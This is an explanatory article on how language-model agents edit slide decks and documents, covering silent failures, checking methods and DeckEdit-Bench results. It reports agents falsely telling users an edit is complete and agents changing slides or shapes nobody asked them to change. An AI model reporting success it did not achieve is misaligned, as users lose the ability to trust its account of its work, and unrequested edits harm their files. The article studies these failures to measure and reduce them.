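# How reliably language-model agents edit slide decks and documents: silent failures, false reports of success and self-checking

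## How does a language-model agent edit a slide deck, and what can it check?

A user describes a change to a slide deck or document in ordinary words, and a language-model agent edits the file and then writes a short message about what it did. The edited file may contain mistakes that triggered no error message, and the agent may report that the job is finished when it isn't.

The example throughout is the request "Change every slide's body font to Times New Roman." It comes from DeckEdit-Bench, a set of editing tasks for decks made by people, introduced in *EditPPT* (Kim, Jung and Choo, 2026). The deck has between 11 and 30 slides, and the request concerns 22 of them, the target slides. A person would find the task tedious but not difficult, while a program has to find the body text on 22 differently arranged slides, change its font and leave everything else alone.

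### The agent loop

An agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model only produces text and cannot open a file itself, so a surrounding program gives it tools, which are named operations with descriptions of the arguments they take. For the font request, the program passes the model the request and the list of tools. The model might then write a call that fetches the text and fonts of slide 1. The program runs the call and adds the result to the conversation. The model reads the result and chooses the next step, such as reading another slide or changing a font. The loop ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of another call.

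After an edit, the model has only the information returned to the conversation. If no tool result describes slide 17 after the change, anything the agent writes about that slide is an inference from its earlier calls. The agent may reread the deck before it stops, and its designers may force it to, but the basic loop can end without any check.

Some systems divide the work among several model roles. In Kim and colleagues' system, EditPPT, a planner reads a text outline of the whole deck and picks the slides, a dispatcher picks the shapes on each slide, and specialists for text, tables, charts, layout and slide-level operations make the changes. A specialist receives its own shapes in full but at most short previews of the other text on the slide, so it cannot check whether the whole deck is finished. EditPPT therefore adds a validator, a program or model that checks an edit afterwards and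 can trigger a repair. If the edit damaged something, a rollback can restore the slide to its state before the attempt.

### Five ways to change a deck

A .pptx file is a zip archive of XML files in the Office Open XML (OOXML) format. Programs mostly work with it through an object model, in which a deck contains slides, slides contain shapes, and the text in a shape is divided into paragraphs and runs. A run is a stretch of text with uniform formatting. It can set its own font or inherit one from the slide's layout, the master slide behind the layout, or the deck's theme. The body font may therefore be set in one place or in two hundred. The file also doesn't reliably mark which text is body text. For example, the decks in DeckEdit-Bench include titles typed into ordinary text boxes.

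Google Slides keeps the deck on a server, and a program edits it by sending requests over the web. Google documents a call named batchUpdate that carries a list of updates. The service validates all of them first and applies none if any is invalid. Otherwise it applies them together and returns a list of replies in the same order, many of them empty. Some replies carry information, such as the ID of a newly created slide or shape, or the number of occurrences changed by a search-and-replace through the deck. A font change uses a different request, which Google's *Class UpdateTextStyleRequest* describes as an update to the styling of text in a shape or table. That request has no reply type, so an agent that sends one for each body text box on the 22 slides gets back the deck's ID and a list of empty replies.

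That response confirms that the service accepted the call, but it doesn't necessarily show what the deck now contains. When other people are editing the same deck, the service may adjust an accepted change to fit their changes.

An agent can also edit the file directly, without presentation software, by writing a script that uses python-pptx, a Python library that represents the contents of a .pptx file as objects. The script opens the deck, goes through the slides, sets the font of each run of text it treats as body text, and saves the result. The agent gets back whatever the script prints, or an error message if the script fails. Setting a font prints nothing, so the agent sees the same output whether the script changed all the body text on slide 17 or found none, unless the agent wrote the script to report how many changes it made.

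The library covers the common operations. For finer control, an agent can unzip the deck, edit its OOXML as text and zip it up again. *PPTArena* (Ofengenden, Man and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent called PPTPilot that chooses between these two routes. It uses scripts for repetitive work across a whole deck, such as translation, and edits the XML directly when it needs exact control over fonts, theme colours, positions or master slides. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, also edits the unpacked XML when it has Anthropic's PPTX skill, an add-on for handling such files. When an agent edits the XML directly, the reply it gets covers only the file operation, such as whether a replacement went through or the archive was written. Presentation software has not yet read the new file, so the reply does not establish that the deck will open.

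The Component Object Model, or COM, is the Windows interface through which one program controls another, here a running copy of PowerPoint. *Talk to Your Slides* (Jung, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses it to run code that the model writes for each request. EditPPT also uses COM, but restricts the model to 37 predefined tools, each of which performs one PowerPoint operation. Setting a font through COM returns no value if it works and an error if PowerPoint rejects the change. The agent can learn more by querying PowerPoint after the edit, because PowerPoint works out which font each run of text inherits and can measure how much room the text takes up on the slide. Kim and colleagues ran one agent with PowerPoint, a file-level editor and Google Slides, and only PowerPoint provided both kinds of information.

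The remaining method is to use the mouse and keyboard, as a person would. The agent clicks into a text box, opens the font list and types a name. After an action it typically receives a screenshot without having to request one, but the screenshot shows only what is on the screen at that moment. Jung and colleagues describe such agents as good at tasks that depend on visual perception, such as arranging objects on a slide, but slow and expensive for structured or repetitive text work. The font request is text work of this kind.

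### The tool's reply, the object model and the rendered slide

Whatever the route, an agent has at most three things to inspect after an edit. How it gets at them differs.

| Route | Reply to a font change | Object model after the edit | Picture of the slide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Slides | Empty reply for each update | Separate call that fetches the deck or one slide | Separate call that returns a link to an image |
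| python-pptx | Nothing, unless the script prints something | Second script that opens the saved file | Needs other software, such as LibreOffice |
| Direct OOXML | Outcome of the file operation | Reading the XML again and tracing inherited formatting | Needs other software, such as LibreOffice |
| PowerPoint through COM | No value, or an error | Further questions to the running copy | Export from PowerPoint |
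| Mouse and keyboard | Screenshot | Only what menus and panels display | The screenshot itself |

The tool's reply is the easiest evidence to get, since the agent receives it without running a separate check. It can show that a call was malformed or named a shape that does not exist. A reply that counts changes is more useful, because a count of zero shows that a replacement found nothing to change. But the reply can't show whether the agent made all the calls that the request required. If the agent overlooks one of the 22 slides, it sends no update for that slide, and the tool accepts every update it did send.

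After an edit, the agent can read the object model again, which is called a read-back. This gives exact values, so the agent can, for example, list the font of every run on every slide and search for anything other than Times New Roman. With a copy of the earlier state, it can also find changes that nobody asked for, such as a box that moved or a page number in a new font. After each attempt at a text or shape edit, EditPPT parses the slide again, computes the differences and passes them to the validator along with the request.

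Reading a slide back after an edit can leave out information the agent needs to check the result. According to Google's description of text styles, inherited styles appear as unset fields in its interface. A run of text can therefore come back with no font, and the agent must look up the parent to learn which font the audience will see. The object model also doesn't always specify what a piece of text is for. EditPPT's parser assigns each shape a role (title, body, footer, page number) from placeholder types and names, and falls back on position and font size when the author used a plain text box. An agent that mistook a caption for a footer before the edit will probably make the same mistake when it rereads the slide, and pass it as correct.

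A render check turns the slide into an image and inspects it, which can reveal text that spills out of its box, overlapping shapes, and text too close in colour to its background. Kim and colleagues describe a case much like the running example. Their system changed the body font of every slide to Calibri, but on one slide the white text in a dark box also turned black and became hard to read. A read-back that checked only font names would have missed this, because the font was correctly set to Calibri.

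An image is weak evidence on other points. Ofengenden and colleagues stress that converting a deck to a bitmap loses a lot of information, including paragraph structure, stacking order, theme colours and master slides. Kim and colleagues consider screenshots unreliable for reading fine-grained style, so an agent may be unable to tell from an image whether a line is in Times New Roman or a similar typeface. A still image of a slide also leaves out speaker notes and transitions. The image depends on the software that rendered it, too. LibreOffice may break a line where PowerPoint does not, and Google Slides substitutes some fonts when it imports a deck.

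Checking an edit also takes extra calls. Google provides calls for reading a deck, reading a page and generating a thumbnail, and the agent has to decide to make each one. Google's *Method* page for thumbnails classes that call as an "expensive read request" for quota purposes. To check every rendered slide after the font request, the agent has to generate 22 images and the model has to examine each one.

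### Names for what can go wrong

An agent can't tell from the deck alone whether the user meant "body font" to include footnotes and source references. To score edits, Kim and colleagues resolved such questions by hand and labelled each shape on the target slides as target, acceptable or forbidden. Target shapes must change as requested. Acceptable shapes may change within stated limits. In a body-font task, for example, a footnote may take the new font but must keep its size, colour and wording. Forbidden shapes must stay as they were. The agents never see these labels.

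Suppose the agent changes the body text on 18 of the 22 slides but misses the other four, and every call returns without an error. This is a silent failure, meaning that the edit is incomplete but no error message or other visible signal shows it. The numbers are based on a real run with a different request, in which EditPPT had to recolour a small section badge on 18 slides and recoloured only 14. On the other four, the specialist made no tool call, the system treated the empty answer as a sign that the slides were already correct, and nothing flagged them.

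If the agent now writes "All slides use Times New Roman for body text", that is a false success, a claim of completion that doesn't match the deck. The term refers to what the agent tells the user, whereas "silent failure" refers to the edit and the signals that accompany it. A false success can also follow a loud failure, for example when a script stops with an error on slide 12 and the agent still tells the user that the work is done.

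Suppose instead that the agent rereads the deck, finds the four slides, fails to repair them and tells the user which ones still have the old font. The task has still failed, but this is an honest failure because the agent reports that the task is unfinished. Since the user knows which four slides are wrong, they can correct them by hand in a minute or two.

Preservation means leaving unchanged everything the user did not ask to change. If the user asks for the body text on all 22 slides to be in Times New Roman, the titles, running headers and page numbers should keep their fonts. An agent that also changes the font of the header and page number on slide 7 has made the requested edit but damaged the slide. Claude Code made this kind of mistake in four body-font tasks in DeckEdit-Bench, where it also restyled headers, page numbers, section labels or titles.

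An over-edit is an unrequested change to a slide the request did not concern. Suppose the deck also contains a divider slide with a title and a photograph but no body text. It is not among the 22 targets, but an agent that loops over every text box in the file will still change its title. DeckEdit-Bench counts the changed divider slide as an over-edit and the restyled header on slide 7 as a loss of preservation. Other benchmarks score unwanted changes differently. PPTArena, for example, includes them in an overall visual score, so preservation figures from different benchmarks are not directly comparable.

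## How can an edit fail when the tool reports no error?

When a script crashes, Talk to Your Slides (Jung and colleagues) sends the error text and failed code back to the model, which writes new code until the script runs or the system reaches its attempt limit. This loop never starts if the script runs but changes the wrong thing or nothing at all. Edits fail without an error for quite different reasons, and a check that catches one kind of failure may miss another.

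### The search text is not in the deck

Suppose a user asks for "Q3 forecast" to become "Q4 forecast" throughout a Google Slides deck, and the slides actually read "Q3 Forecast", with a capital F. The agent sends a batchUpdate call with one search-and-replace request:

```json
{"requests": [{"replaceAllText": {
    "containsText": {"text": "Q3 forecast", "matchCase": true},
    "replaceText": "Q4 forecast"}}]}
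```

The request is well formed, so the service accepts it, but the search respects case and finds nothing to replace. According to Google's *Responses*, the reply to this kind of request has a single field, occurrencesChanged, which holds the number of replacements. For five successful replacements the list of replies would look like this:

```json
{"replies": [{"replaceAllText": {"occurrencesChanged": 5}}]}
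```

With no match the number is zero, but Google's page doesn't specify whether the reply contains a written zero or leaves the field out. Google's general rules for writing such data as JSON, in Protocol Buffers' *ProtoJSON Format*, omit an integer by default if it equals zero and the format doesn't record whether anyone set it. If the Slides service follows that default, the agent receives this:

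```json
{"replies": [{"replaceAllText": {}}]}
```

An agent could easily take that empty reply for an ordinary acknowledgement, because most successful edits get one too, including requests that change a font, insert or delete text, or move a shape. Google defines 14 kinds of reply with content. Nine give the ID of an object that the call created, copied or grouped, three give a count of replacements, and two return a comment or a response to a comment.

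Some developers have prepared for a missing replacement count. Glama, a directory of tools for agents, lists a search-and-replace tool for Google Docs whose output format marks the count as optional. Google's *Mesclar dados em uma apresentação*, a guide to filling a template deck from a spreadsheet, includes a Java sample that prints a message saying it did not find the text if the count is missing. Neither example proves how the Slides service behaves, but an agent would be wise to treat a missing count as zero.

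A script can also discard information in the reply. The samples in Google's guide replace three placeholders, for a customer's name, a case description and a portfolio total, then print the sum of the three replacement counts. If the template contains the name tag twice and has a typo in the case description tag, the sum is still three, as a developer would expect if each tag appeared once, and the customer receives a deck with a raw tag in it. Printing each count separately would expose the mistake. The Go version of the sample also discards the call's error value, so even a rejected request would not stop the script at that point.

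A replacement count above zero doesn't prove that the edit was right. Google treats the search text as a substring unless the caller asks for a regular expression, so replacing "Ann" with "Anna" also turns "Annual report" into "Annaual report", and the count includes that unwanted change. The tool in Sim's *google slides* matches case by default, while the Google Docs tool on Glama ignores it by default, so an agent can't safely assume that one behaves like the other.

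A trial search helps only if it covers the same text as the edit. PolicyLayer's *findAndReplaceInDoc* describes another Google Docs tool, whose trial mode counts matches only in paragraphs, but the real replacement also covers tables, headers and footers. The trial may therefore count zero matches before an edit that changes several places.

Google rejects some bad searches. In *Issue with Google Slides API*, a user of the automation service Make quotes the error for an empty search string, "The match text should not be empty." The caller can also limit a search to certain slides by listing their IDs, and Google returns an error if any of those IDs doesn't match a page. If the agent supplies the ID of a real slide but the wrong one, the request is valid and may find nothing.

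These errors are easy to notice but not always easy to recover from. Suppose the agent sends 22 font changes in one batch, and one of them refers to a shape that doesn't exist. The service applies none of the 22. If the agent corrects the faulty request and resends only that one, the service accepts it, and 21 slides keep their old font. The result is much like a silent failure, because the final call returned no error but most of the changes are missing.

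### The phrase crosses a boundary between text runs

A reader sees a sentence on a slide as one piece of text, but the file may store it in several runs. Jung and colleagues give the example "Multi-agent systems can be improved by prompt engineering", in which the last two words are bold and red. The first run ends after "by" and the second contains "prompt engineering". An agent that wants to reword the end of the sentence might write this script with python-pptx:

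```python
for run in paragraph.runs:
    if "improved by prompt engineering" in run.text:
        run.text = run.text.replace("improved by prompt engineering",
                                    "improved by better prompts")
```

Neither run contains the whole phrase, so the condition is false both times. The script finishes normally, saves the file and prints nothing. A direct search of the slide's XML fails for the same reason, since the tags that close one run and open the next separate "by" from "prompt". The boundary isn't always visible on the slide, because a run can also end where only the spell-checker's language tag changes.

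Joining the runs before searching lets the script find the phrase, but the script still has to decide how to distribute the new words among the old runs. If it assigns the new sentence to the paragraph as a whole, python-pptx puts everything in one run. The text is then correct, but the red emphasis disappears, again without an error.

EditPPT keeps such emphasis with what Kim and colleagues call a style mapper, a model call that matches the new words to the old runs' formatting. Its tools also overwrite a stretch of text in a single step instead of deleting the old words and inserting new ones. In PowerPoint's COM interface, deleting text can also remove a neighbouring space, which joins two words. Google's service seems less exposed to split runs, since Google says it searches the text of a shape. Split runs are mainly a risk for scripts and XML edits that handle one run at a time.

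### The right change in the wrong place

Tools need some way to identify the slide and shape that the agent wants to change, and an address can be valid without being the intended one. ThesisAgents' *PPTX editing & layout* documents an open example of this risk. Its tools address shapes by names such as "title" and "footer" in decks that ThesisAgents itself made. In other decks, which may not use those names, the tools fall back on the position of a shape in the list of shapes that contain text:

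```python
pptx_edit.update_slide("exports/foreign.pptx", slide_index=0,
                       shape_updates={0: "Custom title"})
```

If the tool puts a new title in the first text shape on a slide, and that shape is the page number, the title replaces the page number. The call succeeds, and by default it saves the result over the original file. An agent can also edit the wrong slide, because the library counts slides from zero. Slide 3 in the user's request is slide_index=2, so an agent that passes 3 edits slide 4.

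Addresses can also go out of date during a task. Suppose the user asks the agent to delete slides 4 and 6. After the agent deletes slide 4, the old slide 6 becomes slide 5 and the old slide 7 becomes slide 6. A second call to delete slide 6 then removes a slide the user wanted to keep. To avoid this, Kim and colleagues attach each task to the identifier that PowerPoint gives a slide, which stays the same when other slides move.

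A similar shift happens inside a line of text. PowerPoint counts text positions in UTF-16 units, in which many emoji take up two places, while EditPPT's model counts each character as one. Suppose an agent has to make "Launch" bold in the title "🚀 Launch plan". With the model's numbering, the bold formatting starts one place too early, so it covers the space and "Launc" but not the "h". EditPPT keeps both sets of positions and converts between them.

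The agent can also choose the wrong target before it calls a tool. Kim and colleagues replaced EditPPT's dispatcher and specialists with a single agent that could use all 37 tools, but kept the planner and the validation loop. With the same model, gpt-6-luna, the single agent changed 98 slides outside the request, compared with 9 for the full system. Most of these errors came from conditional requests that applied to the whole deck, where the agent changed slides that didn't meet the condition. One request in DeckEdit-Bench is to recolour every slide title that starts with "DEMO". The colour tool receives a shape and a colour but not the condition, so it can't report an error when the agent picks the wrong slide.

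EditPPT has a guard that checks for side effects by comparing every shape on the slide before and after each call. If a shape outside the call's scope has moved, the guard puts it back, and if such a shape has lost or changed its text, the guard rejects the call. But the dispatcher sets the scope, so when it picks the wrong shape, the guard allows the edit.

### An equal value replaces an inherited one

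Consider a slide in the body-font task whose text already inherits Times New Roman from the layout. An agent that loops over all the body text sets the font anyway:

```python
run.font.name = "Times New Roman"
```

The slide looks the same as before, but in the file the run now has an explicit font that overrides the layout. If the user's company later changes its template to Georgia, this run will stay in Times New Roman while the runs that still inherit their font change. The user may discover the problem months later and have no reason to connect it with the agent's edit.

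EditPPT avoids the problem by having each tool write a formatting value only if it differs from the current one. Kim and colleagues also have the tools drop any style setting that the request didn't mention. Otherwise, a model changing a title's colour might repeat the title's font and size in the same call, and all three would stop inheriting from the layout.

This kind of damage is hard to find afterwards. An image of the slide is identical before and after the edit, and so is the font that PowerPoint reports, because PowerPoint fills in inherited values before reporting them. DeckEdit-Bench's scoring program would not flag the change either. It compares the formatting values the slide displays, which is sensible for checking an edit's visible effect but means that a deck can pass the preservation check with its inheritance broken. To detect the change, an agent has to compare the attributes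 written in the file or use an interface that leaves inherited values blank, as Google's does.

### The agent saw only part of the slide

PPTPilot, the agent from PPTArena, sometimes edits a slide by sending its XML to a model, which returns a rewritten version. Because the model can handle only so much text, PPTPilot cuts XML longer than 30,000 characters to the first 15,000 and the last 15,000. If a slide's XML has 50,000 characters, the model doesn't receive the middle 20,000, which may describe the shapes the user wants to change. If the model then returns what looks like a complete slide, any shapes described in the omitted text can disappear from the deck.

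Kim and colleagues found that 132 of the 582 slides in DeckEdit-Bench, spread over 19 of its 28 decks, exceed the limit. In the worst case they report, a slide edited with Qwen3.8-27B went from 159 shapes to one. A successful file write looks the same for that slide as for a correctly edited one.

With gpt-6-sol, PPTPilot completed only 4 of the 34 tasks in which it edited XML and at least one target slide was over the limit. When it wrote a python-pptx script instead, it completed 31 of 63 tasks with such slides. PPTPilot chooses the method for each task, so the two groups contain different tasks and aren't directly comparable. But when slides were within the limit, it completed about as many tasks with XML as with scripts, so the cut is a likely cause of the low success rate.

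A user would notice most of these failures because they left no usable deck. With gpt-6-sol, 26 of the tasks that used the XML method ended this way, and 25 of those had a target slide over the limit. In the other five of the 30 failures on long slides, PPTPilot returned a usable deck with an incorrect edit, which a user could miss.

Long decks can also make scripted edits fail, though these failures are more visible. PPTPilot's prompt for writing a script includes a summary of the whole deck, and on four long decks the summary was too big for Qwen3.8-27B's context window, so 19 tasks stopped before any edit. An agent can also miss text because its inspection code prints only part of it. The sample code in ThesisAgents' guide prints the first 60 characters of each shape, which keeps the output short, but an agent that relies on it will miss a term that appears later in a paragraph.

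### The text no longer fits its box

Suppose an agent uses a python-pptx script to translate a slide into German. In a narrow box, the script replaces the label "Speed limit" with "Geschwindigkeitsbegrenzung", which has 26 characters instead of 11, and keeps the font, size, colour and position the same. When the agent reads the slide again, every property has the intended value, but on the screen the word sticks out of the box or breaks over two lines and covers the text below.

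Text can overflow its box without an error because python-pptx edits the file without laying out the text. Whether the text fits depends on the font and the space inside the box, and the library doesn't render the slide to check. Some text boxes grow to fit their contents, which keeps the text inside but can make the box cover a chart or a caption.

Limiting the amount of text in advance can reduce the risk. When ThesisAgents generates a deck, it allows 60 characters per bullet across the full width of a slide and 28 in a narrow column. It also cuts section titles at 60 characters and shortens long lists to the first few bullets, with a note of how many were left out. These limits are easy to apply but rough, since 28 capital Ws take up far more room than 28 lower-case i's. They also protect the layout by removing content, which would not suit a user who asked for a faithful translation.

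EditPPT instead uses PowerPoint's own measurements and shrinks text that overflows its box, down to a set minimum size. This prevents many overflows but leaves the text at a font size the user didn't ask for. DeckEdit-Bench's scoring program doesn't detect overflow, so Kim and colleagues examined rendered slides separately to measure how often their edits caused such defects.

### An equation becomes ordinary characters

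In PowerPoint, an equation has a structure that records which part is a numerator, an exponent or the contents of a square root. The COM interface gives a program the characters of an equation but not this structure. Now suppose an agent translates a text box that contains a sentence with a fraction in it. It reads the text, translates the words, leaves the symbols alone and writes the result back:

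```python
shape.TextFrame.TextRange.Text = translated_text
```

PowerPoint accepts an assignment that replaces an equation with plain text, and it returns no value. The symbols may all remain, but a fraction becomes a row of letters and signs. Kim and colleagues show this failure in an earlier version of EditPPT, which turned an equation into plain characters during a translation and repeated some of the symbols in the surrounding text. More than a third of the decks in their benchmark contain equations, so the problem is not limited to a few mathematics lectures.

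Inserting text next to an equation can cause a related fault, in which PowerPoint treats the new words as part of the equation. The current version of EditPPT handles both cases by reading equations from a saved copy of the file, where their structure is intact. It converts each one to LaTeX, a standard notation for writing formulas as text, and puts it between dollar signs in the text that the model receives. The tools then compare the model's translation with the original and change only the parts that differ. If the edit altered an equation, they rebuild it with PowerPoint's own equation commands. With this method, the same translation preserved the equation and the symbols in the text.

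A check that compares only characters could pass a flattened equation, because the characters may be correct. To catch the error, the agent has to look for the equation's structure in the file or check an image of the slide, where the fraction bar is missing.

### Rereading the deck can give wrong answers

Rereading the object model would expose several of these failures, but Kim and colleagues found that PowerPoint's COM interface is unreliable when a program queries the formatting of a whole stretch of text.

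Take the sentence about prompt engineering again, and suppose the user wants all of it in bold. The agent's edit has no effect, so only the last two words are bold, as before. To check, the agent asks PowerPoint whether the sentence is bold:

```python
if text_range.Font.Bold:
    print("Sentence is bold")
```

PowerPoint reports whether text is bold as -1 for yes, 0 for no and -2 for mixed. The correct value here is -2, but Python treats any nonzero number as true, so the script prints that the sentence is bold. Although the agent reread the slide, its check wrongly confirmed the edit, which had not happened.

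Font names have a different fault: PowerPoint can return an empty name for a stretch of text even when every character in it has the same font. If the agent checks the body-font task by searching for the old font, it will miss any text that still uses that font but returns an empty name. Searching for anything other than Times New Roman has the opposite problem, because the agent may flag text that is already correct and replace its inherited formatting with explicit values. EditPPT avoids both faults by reading each character's formatting separately and starting a new run wherever the formatting changes.

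Tables can also mislead an agent. COM doesn't report how far a merged cell extends, so a heading that spans three columns appears as three cells with the same position and size. EditPPT treats such matching cells as one. Old data can mislead an agent too. EditPPT stores its description of each slide to save time and has to discard it after an edit because it would be out of date. Google's call for reading a single slide returns the latest version of the page.

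Kim and colleagues also tested how much the reading method matters by scoring the edited decks of four systems on 34 tasks twice with the same criteria, once from the OOXML files and once from what EditPPT's parser read through COM. The two methods agreed on 98.2% of the requested changes but on only 91.6% of the decisions about whether a slide was damaged. The disagreements led them to find and correct three errors in the program that read the files. The test used earlier versions of both programs, so the figures don't measure the accuracy of the published scores, but they do suggest that unwanted changes are harder to detect reliably than requested ones.

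PowerPoint rewrites some spell-check and language tags every time it saves a deck, so a byte-by-byte comparison would report changes throughout a deck that nobody had edited. Kim and colleagues therefore ignore a fixed list of such differences, along with movements of less than one point. They tested the list by opening and saving all 28 decks without editing them, and their program flagged none of the 10,024 shapes.

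### Which check finds which failure

Comparing the whole deck with an earlier copy catches most of these failures, if the comparison includes the right properties. Detecting overflowing text requires measuring it or viewing an image of the slide, and a broken link to the layout is visible only in the attributes written in the file.

| Mechanism | Tool's reply | Inspection that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
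| Search text not in the deck | Accepted, with a count of zero or possibly no count | Separate count for each replacement, or a search for the old wording that ignores case |
| Phrase split across runs | No output from the script | Search through the joined text of each paragraph |
| Change on the wrong slide or shape | Same reply as for a correct edit | Comparison of every slide with an earlier copy, checked against the request |
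| Equal value written over inherited formatting | Same reply as for a needed change | Comparison of the explicit attributes in the file; a picture or the displayed values will not show it |
| Slide seen only in part | Successful file write | Number and text of shapes before and after, or a picture of the slide |
| Text overflows its box | No value, or no output | Picture of the slide, or PowerPoint's text measurements |
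| Equation turned into characters | No value | Equation structure in the OOXML file, or a picture of the slide |

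## How often is the finished deck or document wrong?

The best agents that Kim and colleagues tested on DeckEdit-Bench got about one task in four wrong. Scoring is strict, so an agent that edits 21 of 22 target slides correctly still fails the task. EditPPT got almost nine in ten target slides right with most models, and Claude Code with Sonnet 5 got about eight in ten right. The task failure rate is the figure that matters to a user who wants to send the deck to a client without looking at it, but the share of correct slides is enough for someone who plans to go through every slide anyway.

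### What DeckEdit-Bench asks for and how it scores the result

The benchmark has 183 tasks on 28 decks with 582 slides. People made the decks, 21 in English and 7 in Korean, for lectures, research talks, business reports and similar purposes. Kim and colleagues wrote the requests deck by deck and preferred ones that call for the same edit on many slides, involve more than one change or are partly open to interpretation. One task is to shrink every figure on slides 5 to 8 by 30%, and another is to translate every Vietnamese passage in a deck into Korean without changing the English slides. The average task concerns 9.4 slides, but the median is 3, because 82 tasks concern a single slide and 36 concern 20 or more. The researchers deliberately chose demanding requests, so the failure rates apply to demanding work like this and may be too high for everyday edits.

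A program compares the original file with the edited one, using the labels target, acceptable and forbidden. A target slide fails if it has none of the required changes. It passes if it has all of them and the target shapes haven't changed in any other way. Anything in between is partial. The program also records whether the agent damaged the slide by changing a shape it should have left alone. A slide is correct only if it passes without damage, and a task is complete only if every target slide is correct and no other slide has changed.

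Kim and colleagues give an example with three target slides. The agent edits the first correctly, makes the right edit to the second but also changes a footer, and does only part of the work on the third. It also changes a fourth slide that the request didn't cover. The task fails, and one of the three target slides is correct. Preservation is two out of three because only the second target slide has damage. Over-edit is one out of four because one of the four slides the agent edited was not a target.

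The preservation score excludes any slide on which the agent missed the target shapes altogether, unless the slide already met the request. An agent can therefore score high on preservation while doing little of the requested work.

The program grades 157 tasks entirely by fixed rules. The other 26 include work with no single right answer, such as a translation or a summary, and gpt-6-luna judges that part of the result. Because gpt-6-luna is also one of the models under test, it could favour its own output, but the ranking of the systems stayed the same when Kim and colleagues left those 26 tasks out.

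### A quarter of the tasks fail even with the best agents

The table gives results for eight of the twelve combinations of agent and model. Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 are Anthropic's models, gpt-6-sol is OpenAI's, and Qwen3.8-27B is an open model that the researchers ran on their own servers.

| Agent | Model | Tasks completed | Target slides correct | Preservation | Over-edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
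| EditPPT | gpt-6-sol | 74.9% | 89.0% | 98.1% | 0.42% |
| EditPPT | Sonnet 5 | 74.3% | 88.8% | 97.6% | 0.30% |
| EditPPT | Qwen3.8-27B | 72.1% | 87.4% | 97.4% | 0.36% |
| EditPPT | Haiku 4.5 | 66.7% | 83.8% | 98.0% | 0.55% |
| Claude Code | Sonnet 5 | 73.8% | 81.5% | 93.9% | 0.88% |
| Claude Code | Haiku 4.5 | 53.6% | 54.4% | 84.7% | 1.55% |
| PPTPilot | gpt-6-sol | 51.4% | 69.1% | 98.3% | 0.68% |
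| Talk to Your Slides | gpt-6-sol | 35.5% | 64.8% | 93.6% | 6.23% |

Kim and colleagues built both EditPPT and the benchmark, and two of the three also worked on Talk to Your Slides. They took some precautions against favouring their own system. Their labels describe the finished deck without assuming a method of editing, and they checked the labels against every system's output before finalising them. They also rescored all the decks with acceptable shapes treated as forbidden, and again with them treated as required. EditPPT lost up to 5.5 points, and its difference from Claude Code with Sonnet 5 was still not significant. These precautions don't remove their influence over which tasks are in the benchmark.

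EditPPT with gpt-6-sol and Claude Code with Sonnet 5 completed almost the same number of the 183 tasks, 137 and 135, but they didn't fail on the same ones. Both completed 117 tasks, EditPPT alone completed another 20, Claude Code alone completed another 18, and neither completed the remaining 28. Some of these differences may be luck, because each system attempted each task only once.

The evidence for a gap in preservation is stronger. Of the slides where Claude Code with Sonnet 5 edited the right shapes, about 6% also had an unrequested change, compared with about 2% for EditPPT with the same model. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 0.5 to 7.5 percentage points. EditPPT cost more, at $0.92 per task against $0.39, and took about three times as long.

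The same model can complete far more tasks in one agent than in another, so its name alone is a poor guide to the state of the finished deck. On a set of 152 tasks, Qwen3.8-27B completed 75.0% inside EditPPT, 53.9% inside PPTPilot and 16.4% inside Talk to Your Slides. The set leaves out 31 tasks on long decks because the model ran so slowly inside Talk to Your Slides that the researchers stopped it after about 100 hours. The three systems differ in their tools, prompts and checks, so this comparison can't show which part of EditPPT makes the difference.

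### What the failed decks look like

PPTPilot with gpt-6-sol returned no changed deck in 36 of the 183 tasks, and 53 of the 147 changed decks it did return were wrong. Across all the runs, agents returned an unchanged deck 22 times, which is easier to overlook than a missing or unreadable file.

EditPPT and Claude Code with Sonnet 5 returned a changed deck for every task, so a user could mistake any of their failures for finished work. EditPPT with gpt-6-sol had 46 failures and Claude Code had 48.

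Claude Code and EditPPT failed nearly the same number of tasks, but Claude Code got about 320 of the 1,720 target slides wrong and EditPPT about 190. A typical failed deck from Claude Code therefore has more wrong slides to repair by hand.

Across all twelve systems, the scoring program graded 1,893 target slides as partial. In 90% of them, the requested change was incomplete, most often because a translation or formatting change had failed on some of the target shapes. In the other 10%, the agent had made the whole requested change but had also altered the target in another way, such as by moving or resizing a box.

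Talk to Your Slides failed mostly by leaving slides unchanged. With gpt-6-sol it missed 261 target slides, more than half of them in tasks that ran to the end without an error. One cause is how it reads grouped shapes. Its parser passes on no more than three shapes per group, identified by name and type but without their wording, so the model can't see the text it should edit. Of the 186 target shapes inside groups, it left 180 unchanged. EditPPT with gpt-6-sol changed 179 of them.

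Talk to Your Slides has a high over-edit rate because the part that plans the work receives only the file's name and the number of slides, and often plans an edit for every slide. On slides that needed no change, its code still rewrote the text formatting, and on some it replaced the automatic slide number with fixed text, which looks right until someone reorders the deck.

Not every failure would bother a user. For example, EditPPT failed with all five models when asked to add a column with the header "Status" to a table. With gpt-6-sol, the column was there but its header was empty, which is a clear mistake. With Sonnet 5, the column and header were both there, but the table had shifted slightly, and the program counted this as an unrequested change. The rules can also be too lenient, since a deck with overflowing text can still pass.

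### Long decks and wide requests

| Agent and model | Decks of 11 to 30 slides | Decks of over 30 slides | Requests for 1 slide | Requests for 20 or more slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EditPPT, gpt-6-sol | 80.2% | 62.5% | 86.6% | 55.6% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 5 | 84.0% | 56.2% | 80.5% | 50.0% |
| PPTPilot, gpt-6-sol | 58.0% | 35.4% | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Talk to Your Slides, gpt-6-sol | 33.3% | 22.9% | 56.1% | 13.9% |

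All four agents completed fewer tasks on decks of more than 30 slides than on medium-length ones. Part of the reason is that tasks on long decks are larger. They involve 18.8 slides on average, compared with 2.3 on decks of ten slides or fewer, and the agent has to find its targets among about ten times as many shapes. The long decks in the benchmark also have more pictures and shapes per slide. Users with long decks still face the drop in completed tasks, but it doesn't prove that length alone confuses an agent.

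Completion also falls as requests involve more slides. Averaged over all twelve systems, it drops from 66.6% for a single slide to 41.0% for 20 slides or more. The decline isn't steady for every system. Claude Code with Sonnet 5 did best on requests involving 6 to 19 slides, completing 82.1% of them. PPTPilot's completion rate barely falls between single-slide requests and those involving 20 or more, because it often failed to return a usable deck even for one slide.

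### Errors come in clusters

Suppose an agent edits each slide correctly with probability 0.89, which is EditPPT's overall rate with gpt-6-sol, and suppose an error on one slide has no bearing on the next. The chance of getting 20 slides right in a row is then

0.89²⁰ ≈ 0.097

or about 10%. For the 22 slides of the body-font request it would be about 8%.

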